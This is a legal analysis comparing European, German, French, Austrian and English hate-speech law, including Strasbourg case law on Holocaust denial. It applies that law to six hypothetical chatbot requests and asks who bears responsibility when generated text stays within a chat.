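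Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher, wrote a book that denied the existence of the gas chambers, called the Holocaust a "myth" and accused people of exploiting it as "Shoah business". French courts convicted him. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the Court rejected the idea that this was historical research and held that the Convention did not protect the denial at all. It reasoned that denying the Holocaust rehabilitates the Nazi regime and accuses the victims of falsifying history, and that it is therefore one of the most serious forms of racial defamation and incitement to hatred of Jews.

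In 2015 the Court applied Article 17 in the case of the comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala, whom a French court had fined €10,000 over a show in Paris. He had brought the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson on stage and asked the audience to applaud him. An actor dressed as a Jewish deportee, in striped pyjamas with a yellow star, then handed Faurisson a prize for "unfrequentability and insolence". M'Bala M'Bala argued that he had been joking, but the Court held that a hateful display disguised as a performance could be as dangerous as a direct attack.

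*Norwood v. the United Kingdom* (2004) is harder to defend. Mark Norwood had put a poster in the window of his flat. It showed the Twin Towers in flames, the words "Islam out of Britain – Protect the British People", and a crescent and star inside a prohibition sign. A British court convicted him. He pointed out that he lived in a rural area with little religious tension, and that nobody had shown that a single Muslim saw the poster. The Court disregarded this and held that a general and vehement attack linking all Muslims to a terrorist act fell outside the Convention's protection.

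Article 17 may apply even when a statement reaches very few people. In *Witzsch v. Germany (no. 2)* (2005), the applicant had denied, in a private letter to a historian, that Hitler and the Nazi party planned the mass killing of Jews. The Court applied Article 17 and found it irrelevant that the statement was private.

If a German court punished someone for handing out the Holocaust-denial leaflet at a rally, a complaint to Strasbourg would almost certainly fail. According to the Court's guide, the Court has "invariably" presumed that Holocaust denial incites hatred or intolerance. It might reject the complaint under Article 17 or examine it under Article 10 first. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), a member of a regional parliament had slipped qualified denial into a speech. The Court examined his case under Article 10 because of his office, but still ruled against him.

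### What moves the result

The Court considers the political climate, whether the words directly or indirectly call for violence or justify hatred, and how likely they are to cause harm. No single factor settles a case. A link to violence can determine whether the Court applies Article 17 or decides the case under Article 10, as two cases about homophobic statements online show. In *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), a private citizen had called gay people "sexual deviants" and expressed disgust. The Court classed this as hate speech but found it too mild for Article 17, then upheld his fine under Article 10. In *Lenis v. Greece* (2023), a senior Orthodox cleric had denied that LGBTI people were human and called for violence against them. The Court applied Article 17, partly because so many Greeks belonged to his church.

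The speaker's position usually matters because it affects how much influence the speech has. The Court strongly protects politicians' political speech but also expects them not to fuel intolerance. It also accepted the dismissal of a French teacher who wrote about "unassimilable Muslim hordes" in his school's newspaper. The medium matters for a similar reason. The Court regards television as more immediate and powerful than print, and it distinguishes a little-read blog from a popular website.

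In *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018), the Court ruled for a man who had posted an abusive blog comment about the police, with talk of burning officers. It read the comment as provocative protest rather than a real call to violence, noted that few people had seen it, and declined to treat the police as a vulnerable minority. It also found no sign that the words were liable to produce imminent unlawful acts. An American court would have asked much the same question, but the Strasbourg Court treats imminence as one consideration among several, and it ruled against Féret without a finding of imminence.

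The Court is more likely to find a violation when the penalty is severe. In *Stomakhin v. Russia* (2018), it accepted that Russia could object to some of an activist's writings justifying terrorism, but found his conviction and five-year prison sentence disproportionate. In *Vejdeland*, the light sentences helped Sweden's case. But the Court accepted Féret's ten-year ban on standing for election, so a severe penalty does not always lead to a violation.

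As with *Brandenburg*, most of these facts are not in the text a chatbot receives. A user who asks for an anti-immigration leaflet seldom says whether they are a party leader, how tense the town is, or whether the leaflets will end up in school lockers.

### What states may punish and what they must

When the Court finds no violation of Article 10, it has decided that a state was allowed to punish the speech, not that other states must do so. Sweden could punish people for the locker leaflets, but a neighbouring country that chose not to would not usually have violated the Convention.

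The Court gives states a wider margin of appreciation where the words incite violence, and a narrower one where they contribute to political debate. In *Soulas and Others v. France* (2008), it gave France wide latitude to punish the publication of a book that called for an ethnic war of reconquest against Muslims, citing the country's difficulties in integrating immigrants and violent clashes with the police. Sweden's government asked for a wide margin in *Vejdeland* partly because its own judges had found the case difficult. This deference lets national laws differ, so the Convention sets outer limits for many rules rather than a single European rule. A developer that says it follows "European law" still has to choose a position within those limits.

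But the Convention requires states to act against some speech. Pijus Beizaras and Mangirdas Levickas, a Lithuanian couple, posted a photograph of themselves kissing on Facebook. It attracted hundreds of hateful comments, some calling for gay people to be killed. Prosecutors refused to open an investigation, and the courts upheld the refusal. In *Case of Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Lithuania had violated the couple's right to private life, taken together with the ban on discrimination, because the authorities' prejudice had kept them from investigating properly. The Court also found that the men had no effective remedy (Voorhoof 2020, *European Court of Human Rights*).

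This duty is narrower than the power to punish. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protection against hate speech* (2025) describes criminal penalties as a last resort. States need them for physical threats and verbal assaults motivated by prejudice, but a civil claim may be enough for other speech. Negative stereotypes about a group can affect its members' private lives, but only if they are severe enough. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a Roma man complained about remarks in an academic book and two dictionaries, and lost because the Turkish courts had weighed his case properly.

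The two Jewish applicants in *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021) had sued a well-known politician over books that accused Jews of genocide against Christians and called the Holocaust a story invented for financial extortion. Bulgaria lost because its courts gave great weight to the politician's freedom of expression and played down the effect his words could have on Jews. A state that gave Jewish residents no remedy against virulent, widely read Holocaust denial might therefore violate the Convention, though the judgment does not require it to make denial a crime.

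The Court applied the duty again on January 7, 2025, in *Minasyan and Others v. Armenia*. A newspaper had published a blacklist of people it accused of serving a "homosexual lobby", with links to their Facebook profiles. Armenian courts rejected claims by those listed, and the Court found a violation. These duties do not fall directly on a chatbot's developer, but a state may have to give people a legal remedy against a company or its users.

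### Whether the threshold is too low

The three dissenters in *Féret* thought the majority had dropped an essential safeguard. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, they would have allowed criminal convictions in political debate only for direct incitement to violence or discriminatory acts. They found no such incitement in the leaflets, thought a potential effect was too weak a reason to convict, and called the sentence disproportionate. Judge András Sajó, who wrote the dissent, warned that judges easily mistake ideas they despise for dangerous ones.

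*Bad Tendencies in the ECtHR's Hate Speech Jurisprudence* compares *Féret* with the American rulings before *Brandenburg* that let governments punish speech for a mere tendency to cause harm. According to the article, the Court used the same reasoning in *Le Pen v. France* (2010). French courts had convicted the National Front's leader for presenting the growth of the Muslim population as a threat, and the Court rejected his complaint.

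In *Vejdeland*, judges who had voted with the majority expressed doubts, and five of the seven judges wrote or joined separate opinions. Spielmann (2012), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Spielmann Joined by Judge Nussberger*, admitted voting "with the greatest hesitation" and quoted Sajó's dissent. Zupančič (2012), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Boštjan M. Zupančič*, would have readily agreed if the judgment had rested mainly on the school setting and the pupils' inability to refuse the leaflets. Yudkivska (2012), in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Yudkivska Joined by Judge Villiger*, complained instead that the Court had missed a chance to take a firmer line on homophobic hate speech.

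The majority's reasoning in *Féret* resembles Waldron's. It held that encouraging people to exclude foreigners attacks those foreigners' rights, and that hateful political speech threatens social peace before anyone commits violence. This is a serious argument for punishing the "couscous clan" poster, but a weaker one for punishing the party programme, much of which proposed changes to asylum, welfare and housing law that voters could debate and reject. The ten-year ban also removed an elected politician from that debate. Zupančič's narrower reasoning would have supported the result in *Vejdeland* without implying that a state can punish someone for handing the same leaflet to adults in the street.

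Legal scholar Natalie Alkiviadou calls the Court's approach a "low threshold hatred paradigm" because it can leave insult and ridicule of minorities unprotected (*Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). She and Mchangama had already criticised the case law as inconsistent in a 2021 work with the same title.

Much of the support for that charge comes from the Court's use of Article 17. The Court denied Norwood any protection over one poster in a window, but found the *Soulas* book not serious enough to exclude. In *Zemmour v. France* (2022), a well-known journalist told a prime-time television audience that Muslims were "invaders" who must choose between Islam and France. The Court agreed that he intended to discriminate, but still kept the case under Article 10. It is difficult to see why the Court treated a poster that perhaps no Muslim saw as the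 more serious abuse.

Norwood, the *Soulas* applicants and Zemmour all lost, but the choice of route still matters because under Article 17 exclusion the state does not have to justify the penalty or show that the speech was likely to do harm. The Court has become more careful since *Perinçek*, which required the abuse of rights to be immediately clear, and it applied that stricter standard in both *Lilliendahl* and *Zemmour*. Holocaust denial cases remain less predictable because the Court still chooses the route case by case. Alkiviadou does not expect Europe to adopt the American rule. In her posts for The Volokh Conspiracy, she asks for more rigorous balancing and a return to *Handyside*, which would probably have changed the result for Féret but not for Garaudy.

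## German incitement law and similar national offences

Within the limits set by the Strasbourg Court, national hate-speech offences vary more than the phrase "European hate-speech law" suggests. Distributing a leaflet that denies the Holocaust can be a crime in Germany, Austria and France, under different conditions in each, but England has no law against denial as such. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code alone contains five separate offences, and a prosecutor has to prove different things for each.

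### The five offences in Section 130

The table follows the text published by the legal database Legislationline.

| Paragraph | What it punishes | Where | Public peace | Penalty | Exemption for education, art, research and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inciting hatred of a group, calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attacking its members' human dignity | Anywhere | Suited to disturb it | Three months to five years in prison | No |
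| 2 | Disseminating such content, or giving it to a minor | Dissemination or public access, except where a minor receives it | No requirement | Up to three years or a fine | Yes |
| 3 | Approving, denying or trivialising Nazi genocide | In public or at a meeting | Suited to disturb it | Up to five years or a fine | Yes |
| 4 | Approving, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates the victims' dignity | In public or at a meeting | Must disturb it | Up to three years or a fine | Yes |
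| 5 | Approving, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes more generally | In public or at a meeting | Suited to disturb it and to stir up hatred or violence | Up to three years or a fine | Yes |

Paragraph 1 protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and also "sections of the population", a phrase broad enough that the Cologne Higher Regional Court applied it to women in 2020. The paragraph originally mentioned only groups. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the anti-discrimination organisation BUG, explains that European Union law required Germany to cover hatred directed at individual members too, and that the Bundestag added them in 2011.

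An attack on human dignity has to go further than an insult. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned convictions over posters that called for sending foreigners home from Augsburg, because the lower courts had not shown that the posters denied foreigners' equal worth as human beings. Féret's party programme made a similar demand, yet the Strasbourg Court let Belgium punish him. In *1 BvR 479/20*, however, the Federal Constitutional Court let stand the conviction of a former leader of the far-right party Die Rechte, who had called the head of a Jewish community an "insolent Jewish functionary" and urged readers online to boycott Jewish organisations. The court considered the effect of the words in context, including the heightened sensitivity, given German history, of "Jew" as a term of abuse.

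Paragraph 2 requires no effect on the public peace. A person who produces or stocks hateful content in order to disseminate it already commits the offence, and Paragraph 6 extends this rule to Holocaust denial. Someone in Munich who has a chatbot write the Holocaust-denial leaflet and prints copies for a rally may therefore have committed a crime before handing any out. Convicting the chatbot's developer would be harder, because the prosecutor would have to show that the developer meant to disseminate the text or help someone else do so.

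The exemption comes from Section 86(4), which covers civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes. It does not apply to Paragraph 1, where it is probably less necessary, because a historian who quotes a Nazi poster to explain how propaganda worked is not inciting hatred, and an artist can still rely on the constitution's guarantee of artistic freedom.

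### Wunsiedel and the exception for Nazi rule

A far-right organiser planned a yearly open-air event in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, in the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel, where Hess was buried. The authorities banned the gathering planned for August 20, 2005, on the ground that it would violate Paragraph 4. The organiser challenged both the ban and the law. He died a few days before the Constitutional Court decided the case in November 2009, but the Court ruled anyway because the same question would arise at many future gatherings.

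Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, generally allows restrictions on opinion only through "general" laws. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *§ 130.4 of the Criminal Code is compatible with Article 5.1* (2009), a law is not general if it targets particular convictions or ideologies from the outset. This test resembles the American ban on viewpoint discrimination. The Court admitted that § 130.4 failed it, since the provision punishes praise of Nazi tyranny but not of other tyrannies.

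Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 130(4) of the Criminal Code under an unwritten exception to the guarantee of free expression. It reasoned that the Basic Law is largely a "counter-concept" to the Nazi regime, and that the guarantee therefore allows laws against propaganda approving of that regime. Paragraph 1 of the section does not need the exception, because it protects groups against attacks from any political direction. American courts would still treat paragraph 1 as viewpoint discrimination.

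The exception frees the legislature only from the requirement that the law be general. The state still may not ban Nazi ideas merely because they might persuade people. The Court interpreted "public peace" narrowly, as the peacefulness of public debate rather than protection from a "poisoning of the intellectual climate". It accepted that approval of Nazi rule usually disturbs the peace in this sense, because people who see their worth and rights called into question again will experience it as an attack. Praising a particular Nazi measure is not automatically a crime, and neither is gathering on a symbolic date. A tribute to Hess could be a crime, because in the circumstances he stood for the regime as a whole.

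The text of the Basic Law contains no such exception, which is the weakness in this reasoning. The exception is also hard to extend, because a government could not rely on it to ban praise of Stalin. A developer who adopted Paragraph 4 as a worldwide rule would need another justification, since the Court's reasons come from Germany's history.

### Two rulings on the same day

On June 22, 2018, three judges of the Constitutional Court decided two cases under Paragraph 3 and reached opposite results.

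Ursula Haverbeck, aged 89, had written articles claiming that the mass murder of Jews never happened and that Auschwitz-Birkenau existed only to keep prisoners fit for work in the arms industry. A regional court sentenced her to two years in prison. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaint against criminal conviction for denial of the Nazi genocide* (2018) explains that freedom of expression does not cover factual claims that are demonstrably untrue and deliberately false. To the extent that Haverbeck was also expressing opinions, the judges found the conviction justified because, in their view, denying the genocide amounts in Germany to condoning it, and can provoke aggression against the people whom deniers accuse of inventing it. A prosecutor therefore does not normally need separate evidence that a denial endangered the public peace. Haverbeck's articles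 showed the danger by repeatedly demanding that members of the Central Council of Jews in Germany correct the accepted history.

In the other case, a man used his website and YouTube channel to publish a recording of someone else attacking a travelling exhibition about the crimes of the German army. The speaker accused the organisers of faking material and Holocaust survivors of making money from lectures, and said that some people had voluntarily followed the SS into the concentration camps. A regional court fined the man €3,000 for trivialising Nazi genocide. The Federal Constitutional Court reversed the conviction and sent the case back (*1 BvR 2083/15*, 2018).

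The judges held that trivialising, unlike denial or approval, does not by itself indicate a threat to the peace. A court has to establish the threat separately, for instance by finding that the words call for illegal action, intimidate people or lower listeners' inhibitions against violence. The regional court had relied on the recording's contempt and its effect on public trust in the law, but these showed only that the recording might poison the public mind. The website was aimed at the far right, but that did not make up for the missing evidence. They wrote that a democratic public should normally answer such statements through debate.

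A leaflet that says the gas chambers never existed will usually violate Paragraph 3, while one that dishonestly flatters the Nazi period may be lawful. Even specialists find the boundary difficult. Elisa Hoven, a law professor and constitutional judge in Saxony, told *Der Spiegel* that if someone gave her 20 incitement cases, she could not predict the outcome of 18, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Gesetzespläne zur Wählbarkeit von Volksverhetzern stoßen auf Kritik*. Even if she was exaggerating, a developer who copied the text of Section 130 into a rule would not get a chatbot that refuses exactly what the law punishes.

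### Plans to tighten Section 130

Germany's coalition parties agreed in 2025 to bar people with several incitement convictions from standing for election. They also promised to tighten the offence, in a passage that Cicero's *Die Bundesregierung verwechselt Einschüchterung mit Frieden* quotes.

On September 30, 2026, the cabinet approved a bill (Deutschlandfunk, *Härtere Strafen für Angriffe auf Polizisten, Ärzte oder Zugbegleiter*, 2026) that would raise the maximum sentence under Paragraph 2 from three years to five (Haufe, *Gesetzentwurf verschärft Schutz für Einsatzkräfte und andere gemeinschaftswichtige Berufe*). It would also let courts bar anyone sentenced to at least a year in prison for incitement from standing for election or holding public office for up to five years. An earlier draft had set the threshold at six months. The blogger Hans-Dieter Nichau points out in *Umstritten*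 (2026) that the bill does not widen the definition of the offence and that people who lost the right to stand could still vote.

The German Bar Association opposes the ban on candidates on constitutional grounds and fears that the measure would encourage radicalisation, according to taz's *Strafrechtsverschärfung*. The newspaper also reports at least 1,773 incitement convictions in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2019. In early October 2026 the Bundestag had not yet voted on the bill.

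Another proposal would extend Section 130 to denial of Israel's right to exist. It comes from the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, and the Deutscher Bundestag announced it in *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). According to taz, the change could cover the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" when used at a demonstration. The bill would face an obvious objection under *Wunsiedel*, because it targets an opinion about one state and that decision's exception for approval of Nazi rule does not clearly extend to it.

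### What European Union law requires

Paragraph 5 came from a dispute over the European Union's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA. It requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. States must also punish public approval, denial and gross trivialisation of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, where this is likely to incite violence or hatred. The list omits sexual orientation, gender and disability, though states may add them in their own laws.

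The decision allows states to limit the offences to speech that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. For denial and gross trivialisation, states may also require a final court ruling that the crime took place. According to the preamble, states' legal and cultural traditions differ too much for full harmonisation.

Germany long maintained that Paragraph 1 already covered what the decision required. The European Commission disagreed and opened infringement proceedings in December 2021. On October 19, 2022, the Bundestag's legal affairs committee inserted Paragraph 5 into an unrelated bill about the criminal records register, and the Bundestag passed the bill the next day. *Welcher Skandal?* (Kubiciel, 2022) describes newspapers and commentators calling this a scandal.

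The committee presented Paragraph 5 as a clarification, but *§ 130 Abs. 5 StGB n.F. und die Meinungsfreiheit* (Bundestag research service, 2022) records a reasonable objection that it can reach speech at an earlier stage than Paragraph 1. Paragraph 1 requires a person to incite hatred, while Paragraph 5 applies to statements that are merely suited to incite it.

Germany also chose not to require a prior court ruling on the crime. The committee saw no reason why denial should depend on such a ruling when approval of the same crime did not. One reason to require a ruling might be that the facts of a recent massacre, unlike those of the Holocaust, are often uncertain. Without a ruling, a person who doubts early reports from a war could face a trial over both his words and the event itself. The prosecutor would still have to show that the words were suited to stir up hatred and disturb the peace.

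### France and Austria

France's main hate-speech offences are in its 1881 law on the freedom of the press. Since 1972, Article 24 has punished public provocation to discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of their origin, ethnicity, nationality, race or religion. Parliament later added sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. The usual maximum is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Prosecutors do not have to show any danger to the public peace, and provocation to discrimination is enough even if the speaker does not urge hatred or violence. The law separately punishes insulting or defaming these groups.

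The Gayssot Act of 1990 made it an offence to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity defined in the Nuremberg tribunal's charter. Garaudy was convicted of denial under this Act. Because the offence is tied to Nuremberg, French judges don't have to decide which history is settled. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides recognised by parliament, which was aimed mainly at denial of the Armenian genocide. Parliament extended the denial offence to other atrocities in 2017, but only where a French or international court has convicted someone of the crime. A person who denies the Armenian genocide may therefore commit no denial offence in France but risk prosecution under Germany's Paragraph 5 if the statement is suited to stir up hatred and disturb the peace.

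Austria punishes Holocaust denial under its Prohibition Act, a law against the revival of Nazism, and requires no danger to the public peace. Germany's test depends more on what the statement might lead other people to do. In OGH (1996), Austria's Supreme Court interpreted Section 3h of the Act as it then stood. Denial meant disputing the Nazi mass crimes outright and at their core, and trivialising them was criminal only if it was gross and concerned more than marginal details. The speaker also had to aim, directly or indirectly, to deny, approve or grossly play down the mass murder.

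### Race and religion in England and Wales

The Public Order Act 1986 sets different thresholds for racial and religious hatred in England and Wales. For racial hatred, the words must be threatening, abusive or insulting, and the speaker must either intend to stir up hatred or be likely to do so in the circumstances. For religious hatred, which Parliament added in 2006, the words must be threatening and the prosecutor must prove intent. Both offences carry a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

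The British government had wanted a lower threshold for religion. Writers and comedians campaigned against it, the House of Lords rewrote the bill, and the government lost one of the deciding House of Commons votes by a margin of one. The resulting law expressly protects criticism, dislike, ridicule, insult and abuse of religions and their practices.

Supporters of the distinction argue that religions consist of beliefs about the world and how to live, which others must be free to mock, whereas skin colour is not a belief. But people may attack "Muslims" when they mean South Asians. English courts treat Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups as well as religious ones, so the same abusive leaflet could be criminal if it concerned Jews and lawful under this Act if it concerned Muslims. Other offences reduce this difference. Norwood, for example, was convicted over his poster for displaying insulting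 material likely to cause alarm or distress, and religious hostility made the offence more serious. Parliament removed the word "insulting" from that offence in 2013.

The offence of stirring up hatred based on sexual orientation has the same high threshold as the religious-hatred offence. The leaflets in *Vejdeland*, which Sweden punished people for distributing, contained no threats, so they would probably not have met it. The Holocaust-denial leaflet would fall under the racial-hatred offence only if its wording was threatening, abusive or insulting and the person distributing it intended to stir up hatred of Jews or was likely to do so. Distributing a version written in a dry academic tone might therefore be legal in England but a crime in France.

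## Six requests judged under each body of law

The Holocaust-denial leaflet is an unusually clear case. The six chatbot requests below show more of the differences between American and European law.

- A, the denial essay: an essay arguing that the Holocaust did not happen, which the user wants to post online.
- B, the expulsion leaflet: an election leaflet calling on the country to expel everyone who belongs to a certain religion.
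- C, the school leaflet: a leaflet for pupils that calls homosexuality harmful to society.
- D, the camps list: a list of reasons for putting Christians in camps.
- E, the attack message: a message telling a crowd outside a building to attack the people inside now.
- F, the history lesson: a lesson that quotes Nazi propaganda and analyses how it worked.

Each result in the table is a prediction of how a court would rule if the chatbot wrote what the user asked for and the user, an adult, then published it in earnest. The essay and the camps list go on an open website, the leaflets go to voters and pupils, the message goes to the crowd, and the lesson goes to a class. The Strasbourg Court judges states rather than speakers, so the results in the Convention column are for a state that imposes a moderate fine under a clear law against the speech. "Firm" means that a court would have to depart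 from settled case law to decide otherwise.

| Request | American law | European Convention | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Denial essay | Lawful (firm) | State may punish (firm) | Crime (firm) |
| B. Expulsion leaflet | Lawful (firm) | State may probably punish | Probably a crime, depending on the wording |
| C. School leaflet | Lawful (firm), though a school may keep it out | State may punish a harsh version; uncertain for a mild one | Uncertain; probably lawful if mild |
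| D. Camps list | Lawful (firm) | State may punish (firm) | Crime (close to firm) |
| E. Attack message | Crime, if the user means it and the crowd is likely to act | State may punish, and may have to (firm) | Crime (firm) |
| F. History lesson | Lawful (firm) | State may not punish (firm) | Lawful, unless the lesson is a pretext |

taz describes pending bills that would let courts bar some people convicted of incitement from standing for election, or make it a crime to deny Israel's right to exist. These bills would therefore not change any result in the German column.

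### The denial essay and the camps list

American courts would protect the denial essay because a ban on it would single out one opinion about history. European courts would just as predictably refuse to protect it. The Volokh Conspiracy lists Richard Williamson, a Catholic bishop whom German courts convicted over a television interview, among the Holocaust deniers whose complaints the Strasbourg Court rejected. He had given the interview in Germany to a Swedish channel and argued that he had meant it for viewers in Sweden. A user in Munich who posted the essay on an American website would have a similarly weak defence. Moving abroad might not help. Under Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, Germany can prosecute German citizens and people whose livelihood is in Germany for posting such content from another country if the public in Germany can see it.

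German law is less certain about essays that stop short of outright denial. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, defines denial as disputing a historically proven fact. Writers usually mix in opinions about museums, reparations or the motives of historians, and German courts must treat a mixed passage as opinion if separating the facts from it would distort its meaning. *JUSTICE* explains that in doubtful cases the constitution's guarantee of free expression still covers such a passage, although a court can convict if the passage meets all the conditions of Section 130. The guarantee might cover an essay that a user gets by asking the chatbot to "raise questions" about how Germany remembers the war, but not one whose whole point is that the genocide never happened.

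The camps list is lawful in the United States even if readers take it seriously. In *Brandenburg*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that teaching the moral necessity of violence in the abstract "is not the same as preparing a group for violent action". A list of reasons on a website does not prepare anyone for a particular act, and most readers would take it as a demand for a government policy rather than a call to seize their neighbours.

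Christians are the largest religious group in most of Europe, but the Strasbourg Court has protected majorities too. In *Belkacem v. Belgium* (2017), a man had posted YouTube videos calling on viewers to dominate non-Muslims, teach them a lesson and fight them. The Court denied him the Convention's protection, even though non-Muslims make up most of the Belgian population.

In Germany the list would fall under the ban on calling for "violent or arbitrary measures" against a religious group, a phrase in Section 130(1) as printed in the MELA Project's *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018). The user's obvious defence is that nobody could carry out such a plan, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in BGH (2006) that an online text stirring up hatred of foreigners living in Germany could be criminal even if it described only a "political utopia" with no prospect of becoming reality.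 American courts would treat the same remoteness as a reason to protect the speaker. The German outcome remains uncertain because a court could find that the audience would recognise the list as satire.

### The two leaflets

The expulsion leaflet is lawful in the United States. Expelling citizens for their religion would plainly violate the Constitution, but voters may campaign for laws that the courts would strike down. Clarence Brandenburg, whose conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 1969, had called for sending Jews to Israel.

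The closest European precedent is from 1979, when two Dutch politicians, Glimmerveen and Hagenbeek, lost a complaint to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time screened cases for the Court. They wanted to remove all non-white people from the Netherlands. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Key theme* (2024), the Commission thought it important that the policy took no account of people's nationality, length of residence or family ties. A leaflet calling for the expulsion of everyone of one religion ignores the same factors. It also goes further than the proposal to send home non-European job-seekers in the party programme that Féret lost his case over.

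The Convention cell is marked "probably" because Féret lost by a single vote and the Court has since protected some calls to treat people differently. In *Baldassi and Others v. France* (2020), a case about activists who urged shoppers to boycott Israeli goods, the Court held that a call for different treatment is not always a call for discrimination. That distinction might help a leaflet opposing residence permits for foreign preachers, but probably not one directed at all followers of a religion, many of them citizens.

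A German prosecutor could again rely on the words "arbitrary measures", but would have to deal with the Constitutional Court's 2010 decision that posters in Augsburg calling for foreigners to be sent home did not clearly deny their equal worth. Defence lawyers would look for a similar lawful reading of the leaflet, for instance that it concerns only foreigners with no right to stay. That reading becomes harder to defend the more closely the chatbot follows the request.

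A court may also have to decide whether the leaflet could disturb the public peace. Hoven and Witting, in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, object that nobody can test this condition empirically and that it leaves courts wide discretion. A prosecutor can avoid the problem by charging the user with dissemination under Paragraph 2, which does not mention the public peace.

The school leaflet is also lawful speech in the United States, and a person on the pavement outside a school may offer it to passing pupils. Schools can restrict its distribution on their grounds, though this doesn't make the leaflet a crime. They can keep strangers out, and under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) a public school can stop pupils' own speech if it would substantially disrupt school work or invade the rights of others.

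In Strasbourg, the case might depend on how the leaflet is distributed. The *Vejdeland* leaflets reached pupils who could not refuse them, and they blamed gay people for HIV and linked them to paedophilia. The user's request contains neither claim. A chatbot could write something equally harsh or something closer to a conservative sermon. The Court has not decided a case about a mild leaflet that pupils were free to turn down, and the outcome would be hard to predict because many of the *Vejdeland* judges had reservations.

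German courts would pay more attention to the wording. Gay people count as a "section of the population" under Section 130, but the leaflet would have to incite hatred of them, call for measures against them, or attack their dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming them. The opinion that homosexuality harms society does not clearly do any of this. Giving hateful content to a minor is a separate offence, but the content must meet the same test, so the young audience matters less than it did in *Vejdeland*.

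German judges disagree about such cases. Olaf Latzel, a Protestant pastor in Bremen, verbally attacked gay people in a marriage seminar that later appeared online. A local court convicted him of incitement in 2020, a regional court acquitted him in 2022, and a higher court overturned the acquittal in 2023. The case ended in 2024 without a verdict, after he agreed to pay €5,000.

### The attack message and the history lesson

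The attack message is the only one of the six texts that could meet the *Brandenburg* test. It calls for an immediate crime, and its recipients are standing at the door. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the crowd was likely to act, which would be difficult if they were just commuters waiting for a bus.

In Germany that likelihood affects the sentence more than whether the speaker is convicted. Section 111 of the Criminal Code, in the text on Legislationline, treats a person who publicly calls for a crime like someone who instigated it. If nobody responds, that person still faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Section 125 sets a penalty of up to three years for influencing a crowd to make it readier for violence. Neither section mentions protected characteristics, so both apply equally whether the people inside are worshippers or bankers.

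The Strasbourg Court gives states extra latitude to restrict speech that incites violence, and here it would probably go further than permitting a restriction. The Convention requires states to protect life, and a state could violate that duty if its police and prosecutors ignored such a message.

All three legal systems would allow the history lesson. In a comparable case in 2021, the Strasbourg Court ruled for the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, which Russia's media regulator had taken action against for quoting a nationalist manifesto next to images that resembled Nazi symbols. The Court ruled this way because the quotations served a journalistic investigation. In Germany, the exemption for teaching and research covers most of Section 130 and also applies to the separate ban on displaying Nazi symbols, so the lesson could include a poster with a swastika.

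The exemption depends on what the user does with the material. Someone could ask for the lesson, delete the analysis and hand out only the quotations, turning the chatbot's lawful text into an unlawful one.

### When the text stays in the chat

When the chatbot finishes writing, usually only the user has seen the text, so most of the crimes in the table have not yet been committed.

The first difficulty is identifying a speaker, because criminal courts punish people and sometimes companies, and a chatbot is neither. A user who posts the denial essay adopts it and is as responsible as if they had written it. Before that, the user has only asked for a text. The developer built the system that produced it, but no employee chose the words or read them. The nearest Strasbourg precedents concern the press. In *Sürek v. Turkey (no. 1)* (1999), the Court held that a magazine's owner shared responsibility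 for hateful readers' letters because he had given the writers an outlet. That reasoning fits a chatbot badly, since the developer gave no outside writer an outlet and the only reader is the person who asked.

Intent is easier to locate, because only the user has a plan for the text. In Germany that plan can matter before the text is shared, since producing hateful content in order to disseminate it is already an offence. If two users receive the same denial essay, one intending to post it and the other to learn how deniers argue, only the first could be guilty, though a court would first have to decide whether typing a prompt counts as producing the text. A model has little evidence of what users intend, because they can lie about their plans and many say nothing. OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's application cannot determine whether there is a separate end user,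 or what that person does or sees.

In German law, a statement is "public" only if outsiders can perceive it, so a statement to one person normally doesn't count. juraexamen.info's *OLG Hamm* describes two Borussia Dortmund supporters who stood outside the stadium after a match in 2014 and sang about building an underground line to Auschwitz. Bystanders could hear them clearly, and the courts convicted them of incitement. A chat with an AI model has no bystanders. Even sharing content with a small group of people may not be enough for incitement. In 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt refused to put police officers on trial for incitement over racist and Nazi content in a closed chat group, because they had not disseminated it.

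Section 130(1) does not require publicity, so a prosecutor could try to use it against the person who asked for the camps list. The text would still have to be suited to disturb the public peace. Trips-Hebert's *Öffentliches Billigen von Völkerrechtsverbrechen und anderen Straftaten* discusses a similar condition in the offence of publicly approving of crimes, and quotes a legal commentary that considers a statement's reach, its audience and the social conditions. A text read only by the person who requested it would almost never meet that condition.

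The Strasbourg Court's case law appears less protective of private statements. The Court denied protection to Witzsch's letter to a historian, although only one person received it. But the German courts had convicted him of disparaging the memory of the dead, an offence that does not require a public statement, and his letter did reach another person. A user alone with a chatbot has not told anyone anything until they share the conversation through a public link or read it aloud at a party meeting.

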